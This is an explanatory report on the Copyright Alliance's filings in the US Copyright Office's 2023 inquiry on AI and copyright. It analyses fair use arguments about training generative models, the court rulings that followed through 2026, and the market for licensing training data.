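# The Copyright Alliance's comments to the US Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry on AI and copyright

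## The Copyright Office inquiry and the Alliance's two filings

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law, asked the public how that law should apply to artificial intelligence. The Copyright Alliance, a nonprofit that advocates for creators and for companies that own copyrights, filed initial comments on October 30 and reply comments on December 6. Both filings deal mainly with generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The central dispute is over developers copying books, pictures, songs and films to build those systems.

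### The law behind the dispute

Section 106(1) of the US Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to copy the work, known as the reproduction right. Training a generative model involves a great deal of copying. A developer collects works, often by scraping them from the web (downloading pages in bulk with a program), and stores them as a dataset. Software then uses the dataset to adjust the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how the model behaves.

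A developer who copies without permission needs a defense, and the usual one is fair use. Section 107 of the Act directs courts to weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether it is commercial, and whether it is transformative, which means that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel gets stronger protection than a largely factual text.
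3. The amount of the work that the user took, and how important that portion was.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together, case by case. A developer may owe damages for every work it copied unless it wins on fair use, in which case it needs no license for that use and owes the copyright owner nothing.

### What the Office asked, and why

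By the summer of 2023, the Office was receiving applications to register works that contained AI-generated material, some of which named an AI system as an author. Copyright owners were also suing AI developers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), the notice that opened the inquiry on August 30, cited seven pending lawsuits, including one by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Senators Chris Coons and Thom Tillis had asked in October 2022 for guidance on what the law around generative AI should be. The Office, which has a statutory duty to conduct studies and advise Congress, wanted to know whether new legislation or regulation was warranted.

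The Copyright Office asked the public 34 numbered questions, many with several parts. On training, it asked when unauthorized use of copyrighted works would be fair use, and whether it matters if a for-profit developer funds research that is nominally noncommercial. It also asked whether market harm under the fourth fair use factor should be measured by AI output's competition with a particular work, with everything by the same author, or with the whole class of works. The choice matters because a model that never reproduces a given detective story might still flood the market for detective stories.

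Other questions concerned permission and payment. The Office asked whether developers should be allowed to use works only if the owners opt in, or by default unless the owners opt out. If the law requires consent, developers could seek licenses from owners directly or through a collective organization. The Office also asked about two schemes that depend less on individual consent. Under a compulsory license, the owner cannot refuse the use, and the law determines how payment is set. Under an extended collective license, an organization negotiates on behalf of all owners in its sector, including those who never joined. The Office also asked whether developers should have to keep and disclose records of the works they train on.

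The rest of the notice was largely about what models produce. The Office considered it clear that US copyright protects only works of human authorship, but asked how much control over a system would make its user an author. It also asked when AI output infringes an existing work and who should be liable, either directly or secondarily (for someone else's infringement). These questions matter even if training is lawful, because a developer with a good defense for its training copies may still be sued over an output that reproduces a protected song.

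The original deadlines were October 18 for comments and November 15 for replies. On September 21, the Office extended the comment deadline to October 30, and on November 15 it extended the reply deadline to December 6, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence Study* page. The Office received more than 10,000 comments. Fair use was the most contentious issue in them, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*.

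### Whom the Alliance speaks for

In its initial comments, the Copyright Alliance (2023) told the Office that it represents the copyright interests of over 2 million individual creators and over 15,000 organizations. The creators range from career professionals to hobbyists. The organizations include film studios, record labels, book publishers, software companies, sports leagues and bodies that develop technical standards. These totals are the Alliance's own and may well extend beyond its direct membership, because a footnote refers to "members (or members of members)". In the same footnote, the Alliance names Adobe, Oracle and Getty as companies that own copyrights and also develop generative AI models.

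The Alliance does not oppose AI outright, which would be difficult for an organization that represents those companies. It calls the development of AI systems "a great achievement of the digital age". It notes that novelists use generative tools to get past writer's block, and that illustrators use them to produce large backgrounds that they combine with original artwork. The film, video game and music industries have used assistive AI for many years. The Alliance cites Getty's image generator, which Getty released with the chipmaker Nvidia, and Adobe's Firefly as examples of responsible training.

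Both examples come from companies connected to the Alliance that have a commercial reason to favor a rule that requires permission. A firm that already owns or licenses a large stock of pictures would probably pay less to comply than a rival that scrapes the web. The examples may still be good ones, but it is unclear how far they apply beyond stock images.

The mixed membership also limits how specific the Copyright Alliance can be. It stresses that members' interests vary with the size of the owner, the type of work, the way an industry licenses its works and the member's own plans for using AI. The harms it lists reflect these differences. Illustrators face users who fine-tune an image model, or train it further, on as few as 20 to 30 pictures. Recording artists face models that reconstruct their voices, and news publishers face a threat to the business model that pays for reporting. A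 law written for any one of these problems would do little for the others, and the Alliance leaves industry-specific legislation to each industry.

The Alliance says all its members support a set of core principles, which it condenses into one sentence: "We support responsible, respectful, and ethical development and use of AI." Few AI companies would object to that, but the Alliance goes further when it says what respect would involve. It wants policymakers to uphold the purposes of the copyright system and the rights of owners as the technology develops, and it complains that developers have chosen to copy on a large scale without those owners' consent or input.

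The Alliance also wants policymakers to consider the economic importance of its members' industries. It cites a report by the International Intellectual Property Alliance, another copyright industry group, which put the contribution of the "total" copyright industries at more than $2.9 trillion in 2021, or 12.52% of the US economy, with nearly 16.1 million workers. This figure covers more than the core copyright industries. It measures what the industries produce and does not show how much of that output would disappear if training were fair use.

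### The quarrel over words

The Copyright Alliance spends several paragraphs defining its terms before it answers the Office's questions. It uses "ingestion" to mean every activity involved in building a training dataset and feeding it into a model, from scraping and curation onward, whoever carries it out. A university group that assembles a dataset but never trains anything on it is therefore engaged in ingestion, as is the company that later uses the dataset. The Alliance limits its answers to generative AI and excludes older analytical systems that classify data or detect patterns. The Office had framed its inquiry into training more broadly because the same model can sometimes be used in both kinds of system, so the distinction is less clear in practice than the Alliance makes it.

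The Alliance objects most firmly to the word "data". It argues that data are facts such as measurements and statistics, while books, films and photographs are works of creative expression. It relies on *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, in which the Supreme Court held that facts are not copyrightable. In the Alliance's view, calling a novel data treats it as if it lacked the creative expression that earns it protection.

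This is correct as a statement of copyright law, but it proves less than the Alliance seems to want. Programmers use "data" for anything a computer processes, and no author loses a copyright because an engineer describes a manuscript that way. The word matters more because calling a book "data" makes it sound natural, before anyone has argued for it, that a developer takes only information from the book, which copyright does not protect. Meta, which develops the Llama language models, told the Office that the sole purpose of training is to extract information from training data.

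The Alliance also objects to "learn", "unlearn", "hallucinate" and "create". In its view, these words make the operations of a machine sound human, devalue human creativity and favor AI companies. A person who learns from a library book infringes nothing, so developers benefit when readers think of training in the same way. The U.S. Copyright Office had used such language in the glossary to its notice, which defines machine learning by the ability to "automatically learn and improve", although elsewhere the Office put "learning" in quotation marks. The Alliance's own wording is slanted too, since its filing says that generative models "manufacture" their output. Whichever side's words a court adopted, it would still have to apply the four fair use factors to what the developer copied and why.

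### What the reply adds

In its December reply comments, the Copyright Alliance (2023) responded to only a selection of the many comments on the docket, and it warned the Office not to treat its silence on the rest as agreement. Its opponents on fair use include Anthropic, Meta, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the Authors Alliance, an authors' organization that is much more favorable to treating training as fair use.

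One addition is a sustained argument from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023. The case concerned a magazine license for a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Alliance accuses several commenters of treating a transformative purpose as practically decisive for fair use, when after *Warhol* it is only one consideration within the first factor.

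In October the Alliance had argued that three decisions do not excuse all AI training: *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, both about the reverse engineering of video game systems, and the Google Books case. Its reply also addresses five more decisions, all of which found fair use. *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* involved thumbnail pictures in image search, *iParadigms* a service that checks student papers for plagiarism, *HathiTrust* a searchable library of scanned books, and *Field v. Google* stored copies of web pages. The Alliance responds to each in broadly the same way, arguing that the judges looked beyond the act of copying to its ultimate purpose, and that a search index does not compete with a photograph in the way that an image generator may.

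The Alliance's legal claim is narrower than its tone sometimes suggests. It denies that training is categorically fair use and asks courts to judge each fair use defense on its facts, so a developer could accept this position and still win its own case.

### The Office's report and the fight over the Register

The Alliance had hoped that the Office would publish its results early in 2024. The Office took longer and issued its report in parts. Part 1, published on July 31, 2024, covers digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. The Office recommended a federal law on them, according to its overview page, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. Part 2, published on January 29, 2025, covers whether copyright protects AI output.

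The U.S. Copyright Office released the part on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), as a "pre-publication version" on May 9, 2025. On the title page, the Office said it was responding to congressional inquiries and stakeholder interest, and promised a final version "in the near future" with no substantive changes expected. In August 2026 the Office still had only the pre-publication text on its study page, and promised the final one "in the future". Jenifer Wallis, summarizing the report for the law firm Munck Wilson, writes that the Office found no blanket fair use defense for training and favored letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. The report does not bind courts, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

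Part of the uncertainty around the document comes from the administration's attempt to dismiss the official who issued it. Shira Perlmutter has been Register of Copyrights, the head of the Office, since October 2020. The Librarian of Congress appoints the Register, and on May 8, 2025, President Trump fired the Librarian, Carla Hayden. He later named Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche to replace Hayden, according to SCOTUSblog. Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal* reported that the administration moved to dismiss Perlmutter the day after she released the training report. The timing alone does not establish that the report was the reason.

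Perlmutter sued, arguing that Blanche was not properly appointed and so could not remove her. On September 10, 2025, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ordered the administration not to interfere with her work during the appeal (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Judge Florence Pan, joined by Judge Michelle Childs, wrote that the Register sits within the legislative branch and that only the Librarian can remove her. Judge Justin Walker dissented, arguing that the Library's copyright functions belong to the executive branch. On October 1, the full court declined to reconsider the order (D.C. Circuit, *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, 2025).

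The Supreme Court left that arrangement in place on June 30, 2026. It refused to let the administration remove Perlmutter while her case continues, but said it was not ruling on the merits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The administration has also urged the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her. It argued that a Supreme Court decision protecting Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, does not entitle Perlmutter to stay in office during her challenge, as Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reported. She has therefore kept the post, but there is no final decision on whether the president's appointees can remove her.

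In June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, which would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and make the Register a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. In Techdirt's *Congress Just Rushed Through A Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (2026), Joe Mullin urged the Senate to reject the bill, arguing that it would make an already influential office more political.

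## Why the Alliance says fair use does not generally excuse training

The Copyright Alliance says that training on copyrighted works is "not categorically a fair use", so courts must look at the facts of each system. It goes further and predicts that a typical commercial system's training is "particularly unlikely" to qualify when the system generates works that compete with those it copied.

The Alliance's claim that training is not categorically fair use is hard to dispute. Section 107 lists criticism, teaching and research as examples of uses that may be fair, and even those can fail to qualify. Some developers did hold the view the Alliance was rejecting. OpenAI told the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2019 that the fair use factors, properly applied, require a finding of fair use for training AI systems. The Alliance's prediction about commercial systems is a stronger claim. It depends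 on what counts as the purpose of training and on what a model takes from the works, and developers dispute the Alliance's view of both.

### Why training needs a defense at all

Fair use is a defense to infringement, so the Alliance first argues that training infringes unless a defense applies. Under the Copyright Act, a copy exists once someone fixes a work in a form that people can perceive, directly or with a machine, for "more than transitory duration". The Alliance cites *MAI v. Peak* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a copy in a computer's working memory can meet this definition. Training copies usually last far longer. Matthew Sag, a law professor who defends training as fair use, told a Copyright Office webinar that developers store the files for months.

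A dataset that contains only links does not avoid the problem, because someone must download the linked works before a model can train on them. Deleting the files afterwards does not help either, because making the copy is the infringement.

The Alliance says that copying works for training and producing output are two separate possible infringements. It says defenders of training confuse the two when they argue, as they often do, that a model's output rarely resembles any one work. Courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" when they are not identical, as with most AI output. They don't need that test for a training copy, which reproduces the whole work exactly. The Alliance complains that OpenAI's early motions to dismiss authors' lawsuits disputed the similarity of outputs and did not address the copies made for training.

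In its reply, the Copyright Alliance also cites the case of VidAngel, a company that broke films into about 1,300 encrypted fragments, none longer than ten seconds. VidAngel argued that these were only "intermediate" copies, which no customer could watch. A federal court in California held that the fragments were still copies, because VidAngel's software could read them.

This part of the argument is sound, but it leaves open whether the copying is fair use. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the Ninth Circuit said that the reproduction right covers intermediate copying, but then excused Accolade's copying as fair use.

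### The purpose of a music model

Under the first fair use factor, developers say that training has a different purpose from a song or a novel because it extracts information about patterns. The Copyright Alliance thinks the inquiry should also consider why the developer wants those patterns.

The Alliance's main example is a model that generates music. Musicians make recordings for people to listen to and enjoy, and the developer copies those recordings to train a system whose output is also for people to enjoy. The Alliance concludes that the recordings and the output have the same purpose, and that calling the step between them "training" does not change this.

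The Alliance cites *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected a fair use defense for a company researcher who photocopied journal articles for his files. The judges observed that the general nature of someone's business was not enough to justify copying. A newspaper, for example, could not fill its reporters' shelves with photocopied books on journalism just because its business is news reporting.

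The Alliance relies most on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which it reads as setting three requirements:

- Courts should judge the specific use in dispute. Warhol's portrait and Goldsmith's photograph had both illustrated magazine stories about Prince. Justice Gorsuch suggested in a concurring opinion that showing the portrait in a nonprofit museum might well have been fair.
- Copying needs a justification, and a "particularly compelling" one if the new use is commercial and has much the same purpose as the original. A parody can justify borrowing from a song because it comments on that song. A music generator makes no comment on the recordings it copied.
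- A developer with a transformative purpose must still contend with the commercial character of its product and with the other three factors.

Meta told the Office that copying had an "overwhelming justification" because a model needs far more material than a developer could reasonably license work by work. The Alliance replies that wanting everything on the internet is different from needing it, and cites Adobe's Firefly as a model built without indiscriminate scraping.

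The music model is probably the Alliance's easiest case, because it is trained on recordings and produces recordings. A language model trained partly on novels may be used mostly to correct computer code, summarize contracts and translate letters, which are not the purposes for which people read novels. The Alliance concedes that a model built for completely different purposes could be transformative. In its reply, it also warns commenters against applying an analysis of one kind of model to others, and that warning applies to its own music example.

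Much also depends on how broadly a court describes the purpose. A song and a song generator share a purpose if it is described as "giving people music to enjoy," but not if the purpose of training is described as "finding out how songs are put together." *Warhol* directs courts to look at the specific use, but that case concerned a single use of a portrait, on a magazine cover. A general-purpose model has many uses, most of them unknown when its developer makes the training copies.

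### The works and the amount copied

The Alliance deals with factors two and three more briefly. It says factor two tends to count against developers because they seek out creative works for their value in training. It adds that unpublished works get extra protection, and that many of the pictures and songs developers scrape may legally be unpublished, since the Copyright Office does not treat online display alone as publication.

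On factor three, the Alliance says that copying entire works weighs against fair use or is neutral at best, since courts accept whole copies when a justified purpose requires them. Meta and others argued that the amount used is negligible because each work has a tiny influence on the finished model. The Alliance responds that the size of the defendant's product is irrelevant because section 107 measures the portion taken against "the copyrighted work as a whole", which is a correct reading of the text.

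### The reverse engineering and search cases

Developers rely on decisions in which courts excused copying complete works. The Copyright Alliance divides most of these decisions into reverse engineering cases and search cases.

In *Sega*, the game maker Accolade copied the code of Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix*, Connectix copied the software inside the PlayStation to write a program that played PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Both defendants won. The Alliance gives two main reasons why AI developers cannot rely on these cases. The copied works were functional software, which gets weaker protection than novels or paintings, and copying was the only way to access the unprotected parts that make products compatible. The Alliance places the same limits on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court excused Google's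 reuse of software code.

These cases are a bigger problem for the Alliance's argument than it admits. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, and the Connectix program competed with Sony's console. The courts still found fair use in both cases because the defendants had taken only what copyright doesn't protect and had written their own products. If a model likewise takes only unprotected material from books, its competing text may matter much less than the Alliance thinks.

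The search cases are easier to distinguish from AI training. Google scanned more than 20 million books, but showed users only short snippets and protected its copies from hackers. The Second Circuit said even this tested the boundaries of fair use. The same court approved full-text searching in *HathiTrust* because a list of search results serves a different purpose from a book. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the thumbnails directed users to the originals, whereas an image generator's output may replace them.

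The Alliance also finds its final-purpose rule in these decisions. In *Arriba*, the judges considered why the company displayed thumbnails in its search results, not only that it shrank the photographs. On this reading, a court should ask why a model generates pictures.

Two of the precedents fit this scheme badly. In *HathiTrust*, the court also held that giving readers with print disabilities access to whole books was fair use, though not transformative. The Alliance explains this by citing a congressional report that had named such copying as fair. *iParadigms*, the plagiarism-checking case, involved neither search nor reverse engineering. In a footnote, the Alliance leaves it out of its two groups and calls its facts unique.

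The Alliance also questions whether decisions before *Warhol* that depended on transformative use are still good law. It cites research finding that defendants won every case from 2006 to 2010 in which the court called the use transformative. But if *Arriba* and the other earlier decisions are now in doubt, so is the support they give to the final-purpose rule that the Alliance takes from them.

### Patterns, expression and spellcheckers

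The developers' best answer is that training extracts material that copyright does not protect. In the passages the Copyright Alliance quotes, Anthropic told the Office that it trains Claude by deriving "facts, patterns, relationships, concepts, and other uncopyrightable information". Google and OpenAI described training as analyzing word order, frequency and syntax. OpenAI added that courts have routinely allowed copying when it is technically necessary to extract unprotected material.

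Professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag put the argument in legal terms. They define non-expressive use as copying that does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience, and they say courts have consistently found it fair, including in cases about search and reverse engineering.

The Alliance first objects that no statute or court has recognized a fair use category called "non-expressive use." This objection is weak, since the word "transformative" does not appear in section 107 either. Judges developed that idea from cases, and they could do the same with non-expressive use.

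The Alliance also argues that generative AI is plainly expressive because it produces stories, songs and pictures. But this answers a somewhat different question from the professors', which is whether the *original author's* expression reaches a new audience. A generated song can be expressive without containing any of the songs the model trained on.

The Alliance's third and strongest reply is that a writer's expression consists of choosing words and arranging them into sentences and paragraphs, so a developer that extracts the relationships between words may be extracting what copyright protects. Models sometimes reproduce that expression outright. One Alliance member reported that it asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of several songs it owned and received them word for word. Music publishers suing Anthropic alleged that Claude did the same.

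These examples show that a model can retain protected expression, though not everything it retains is necessarily protected. Copyright covers the exact wording of a chorus but not the fact that "heart" appears near "broken" in thousands of songs. A court would need evidence of how much of each a particular model holds, which fits the case-by-case approach the Alliance recommends.

The Alliance compares language models with spellcheckers, grammar tools and autocomplete, which it says also analyze the structure of language but don't copy huge numbers of works. It argues that if developers of language models wanted only structure and syntax, they too could use small collections of works with permission. The Alliance concludes that these developers copy so much because they want the expression in the works.

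The comparison does expose a weakness in how developers described their products. A system that learned only syntax could not write a passable detective story, and the word "syntax" understates what developers hope to get from novels.

The comparison does not prove, though, that models take protected expression. A spellchecker needs a word list and some rules, while a language model has to answer questions about chemistry, follow an argument and recognize sarcasm. Much of what it needs for this is factual knowledge and ordinary usage, which nobody owns, so it may need far more text than a spellchecker without needing more of any author's protected expression. Autocomplete is a particularly risky example for the Alliance because it predicts likely next words from patterns in earlier text, roughly as a language model does. The Alliance also offers thin evidence that such tools use copyrighted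 text with permission. It refers to its own research and cites the terms of service of one company, Grammarly.

### Pirated copies and data laundering

Many of the works used for training came from pirate sites. The Copyright Alliance cites lawsuits alleging that OpenAI and others trained on books from collections such as Library Genesis and Z-Library. It argues that a developer who knew, or should have known, that its sources were illegal has a much weaker fair use defense.

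The Alliance relies on *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which the Supreme Court counted a magazine's knowing use of a "purloined manuscript" against it. In *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), an appeals court denied fair use to Atari, which had obtained Nintendo's source code by giving the Copyright Office false information. The Alliance says that developers who scrape the whole web must know they are collecting stolen works, and that these precedents may bar them from claiming fair use at all.

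The Alliance had softened this position by December. The three professors had argued that copying from an infringing source can still be fair use. The Alliance agreed, and acknowledged that the case law on good and bad faith is unclear. It maintained only that AI developers have no justification for copying from infringing sources, because they have lawful alternatives. It also found a weak citation in the professors' argument, a paper that drew on three cases that, according to the Alliance, never considered fair use.

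The professors had also cited the Copyright Office's 2021 conclusion that text and data mining by researchers was likely to be fair. The Alliance points out that the Office attached conditions requiring researchers to use lawfully acquired copies, keep them secure, and view the works only to verify their findings.

The Alliance also objects to what it calls data laundering, in which a company pays a university or nonprofit to build a dataset under the more generous treatment research receives, then uses the dataset commercially. It names Stability AI, which funded the German nonprofit LAION to create a dataset covering billions of images and used it to train its own models.

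The Alliance wants courts to judge each party's copying separately, according to that party's purpose when it made the copies. A nonprofit would be responsible for the copies it made, and a company could not rely on the nonprofit's research purpose for its own product. This follows naturally from *Warhol*. The Alliance also suggests presuming a commercial purpose whenever a for-profit developer funds nonprofit research. This presumption is harder to reconcile with its insistence on examining the facts of each case, because some companies fund research that they never turn into a product.

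### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with relevant court opinions. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, accusing Ross of training the search engine on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw research service, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

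In February 2025, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals court judge sitting as a trial judge in the federal district court in Delaware, revised his 2023 opinion and granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment on fair use. He held that Ross's use was "not transformative" because Ross had taken the headnotes to help build a competing research tool. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explained, he applied *Warhol* and rejected Ross's argument that this was excusable intermediate copying, distinguishing *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Google v. Oracle*. The Alliance had urged courts to treat the first factor and those precedents in much the same way.

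The Alliance had expected factor three to be neutral at best for a developer. However, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, the court found that factors two and three favored Ross, though factors one and four outweighed them.

The disagreement over how broadly to describe a purpose continued on appeal. The Authors Alliance (2025) argued in a friend-of-the-court brief that a distinct purpose favors the copier even if the two companies are in the same broad line of business. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, reported that the judges spent much of the June hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

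The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Ross had aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used its materials for "a highly similar purpose".

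The ruling against Ross is the best support so far for the Alliance's view that courts should consider the product and not just the training. Ross's product was a search tool, which the Alliance had treated as the safer kind of system. The tool directed users to court opinions and generated no text of its own, but Ross lost because it meant the tool to compete with the service whose headnotes it had copied.

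The ruling's reach is uncertain. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that Ross's system was not generative, that headnotes are not very creative, and that Ross competed more directly with its opponent than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do with theirs. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately.

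In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), on the Copyright Alliance's blog, Madigan treated the court's reasoning as a threat to generative AI developers too. Dave Hansen wrote in the Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had done "a disservice to fair use". He also thought it had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

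### Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge William Alsup had already reached the opposite conclusion about training in June 2025, in a generative AI case that book authors brought against Anthropic. He held that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic is a commercial developer and its model writes text, so the ruling on training is a serious setback for the Alliance's prediction about commercial systems.

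The Alliance did better on piracy, although Alsup's ruling did not quite follow its argument that pirated sources would undermine the fair use defense for training. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, Alsup analyzed the training separately from the storage of pirated copies in a central library. The piracy therefore made Anthropic liable for the library but did not weaken its fair use defense for training.

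Anthropic settled that liability for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Mills calls the figure a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material, but it is more plausibly a benchmark for those that keep pirated libraries, since Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training. A developer that bought and scanned its books would have less reason to pay that much.

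Another ruling from June 2025, *Kadrey v. Meta*, depended largely on evidence of market harm. EconoTimes stresses that both decisions were limited to the evidence before the judges. The Copyright Office's May 2025 report said that some training uses may be fair and others may not, which supports the Alliance's view that there is no categorical rule. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of November 5, 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

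## Market harm and the claim that licenses are available

The Copyright Alliance says that the fourth fair use factor, market harm, is often the most important. It argues that training harms owners in two ways: a model's output may replace the works it was trained on, and owners lose license fees when developers copy without permission. An owner can suffer one harm without the other. An illustrator may lose commissions to an image generator even if no developer would have bought a license from her, and a journal publisher may lose license fees for training while keeping all its subscribers.

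### Outputs that replace the originals

The Alliance's example is Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist whose fantasy landscapes many media companies have licensed. It cites a 2022 report that people had used his name in Stable Diffusion prompts more than 93,000 times. The Alliance predicts that companies that would once have licensed such pictures will now generate substitutes. It distinguishes sharply between ordinary competition from a machine and competition that is "only possible" because a developer copied the artist's own work.

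This is thin evidence of lost income. Many of the people who typed Rutkowski's name were probably trying out a new program and would never have hired an illustrator, and the Alliance gives no figures for his earnings. It also concedes elsewhere that imitating an artist's style is not infringement, so most pictures in his style may be lawful in themselves. The legal question is whether a court may count competition from lawful pictures against the earlier copying that made them possible.

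The Copyright Office asked whether courts should measure harm to a particular work, to an author's whole output or to a class of works, and the Alliance answered that all three count. It says earlier cases focused on particular works because that was where the harm occurred. It also asks courts to consider what would happen if the copying became widespread, a test the Supreme Court used in *Sony v. Universal* (1984).

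The wording of section 107 is an obstacle to the Alliance's argument because it refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", in the singular, and the Alliance itself relied on that wording under factor three. A narrower version of the argument fits the text better. If large numbers of AI-written detective stories reduce the sales of a particular detective story, a court can count that loss without giving the author any claim over detective stories in general.

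### Market dilution in Kadrey v. Meta

Vince Chhabria, a federal district judge in San Francisco, considered this theory of market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use, but mainly because the authors had argued their case badly.

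Llama could not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even when testers tried to make it. Meta also presented expert evidence that the training had not affected the books' sales. The plaintiffs had barely raised dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it. Chhabria nevertheless wrote that owners who could prove dilution would often win on the fourth factor, and therefore win the case. He expected dilution to threaten typical romance or spy novels more than books by famous authors. Because the case was not a class action, his ruling settled only the thirteen plaintiffs' claims.

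Judge Alsup had rejected the same theory two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared the plaintiffs' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Chhabria thought the comparison was a poor one, because teaching children to write doesn't give other people a tool for producing countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

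The Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution argument a month before either ruling. In its May 2025 report on training, it said that the speed and scale of AI output posed a serious risk to markets for works of the same kind, though it admitted that this was "uncharted territory". The Office and one federal judge therefore support the Alliance's 2023 proposal, although the judge's remarks did not decide his case.

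The market dilution theory is now at issue in *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a group of lawsuits in New York. CCIA, a technology trade group that argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training is fair use, regards those lawsuits as the most important opportunity yet for a ruling. The Authors Alliance has filed a brief against market dilution, warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 56 briefs from outside parties, including this one.

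That is a serious concern. A novelist who studies a hundred thrillers and then writes twenty also adds to the competition, and nobody thinks she owes the earlier authors anything. Chhabria answers that scale makes the difference, which is persuasive for a system that can write thousands of thrillers in a day. But courts would still have to decide how much competition is too much, and separate one model's effect from that of every other model on sale.

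### Lost license fees and the circularity objection

For the second harm, the Alliance relies on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a case about photocopied journal articles. In that case, the Second Circuit said that a copyright owner may generally demand a royalty for use of a work, and that courts may consider the effect on potential licensing revenue. The Alliance adds that the owner need not have entered a market yet, since section 107 refers to the "potential" market.

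Critics say this reasoning is circular. Any unlicensed use costs the owner the fee the user might have paid, but the owner is entitled to that fee only if the use is not fair. A court that counts the missing fee as harm therefore assumes the use is unfair before deciding whether it is.

The judges in *Texaco* tried to limit the problem by counting only lost revenue from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The journal publishers met this test because companies could already buy photocopying licenses through the Copyright Clearance Center, a collective licensing organization.

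The Copyright Alliance points out that several defendants won partly because no comparable market existed. In *Field v. Google*, the court found no evidence that a market for licensing stored copies of web pages existed or was likely to develop. In *iParadigms*, the only market for the students' papers would have been among other students who wanted to cheat. Developers now sign training licenses, so the Alliance says they can't rely on this part of those decisions.

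The limit in *Texaco* stops an owner from inventing a market for a lawsuit, but it does not fully remove the circularity. A developer that expects to win on fair use may still buy a license to avoid the cost of litigation or to get well-organized files. If courts then treat that license as proof of a market, it weakens the fair use defense for other developers.

Chhabria and Alsup disagreed about dilution, but neither would count lost training fees as harm. Judge Bibas had taken the opposite view in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where he held that the effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough. According to Mills, the Third Circuit went further on appeal and ruled that training is not fair use when a licensing market for the material exists or is emerging. Mills's summary may be too broad, because Ross competed so directly with Thomson Reuters.

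The Copyright Office took a position between these. It said that unlicensed training should count against the developer under factor four where licenses are available or likely to be feasible. Where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, it said, there is no functioning market to harm and the factor may favor fair use.

### The market in 2023

The Alliance told the Office that the licensing market was growing quickly. Its main examples were these:

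- OpenAI had agreed to license news stories from the Associated Press.
- Shutterstock had signed a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with images, video, music and the accompanying metadata.
- Nvidia and Getty Images were building image models trained only on licensed content.
- Bria, a start-up, was licensing pictures from Getty and from individual photographers and artists.
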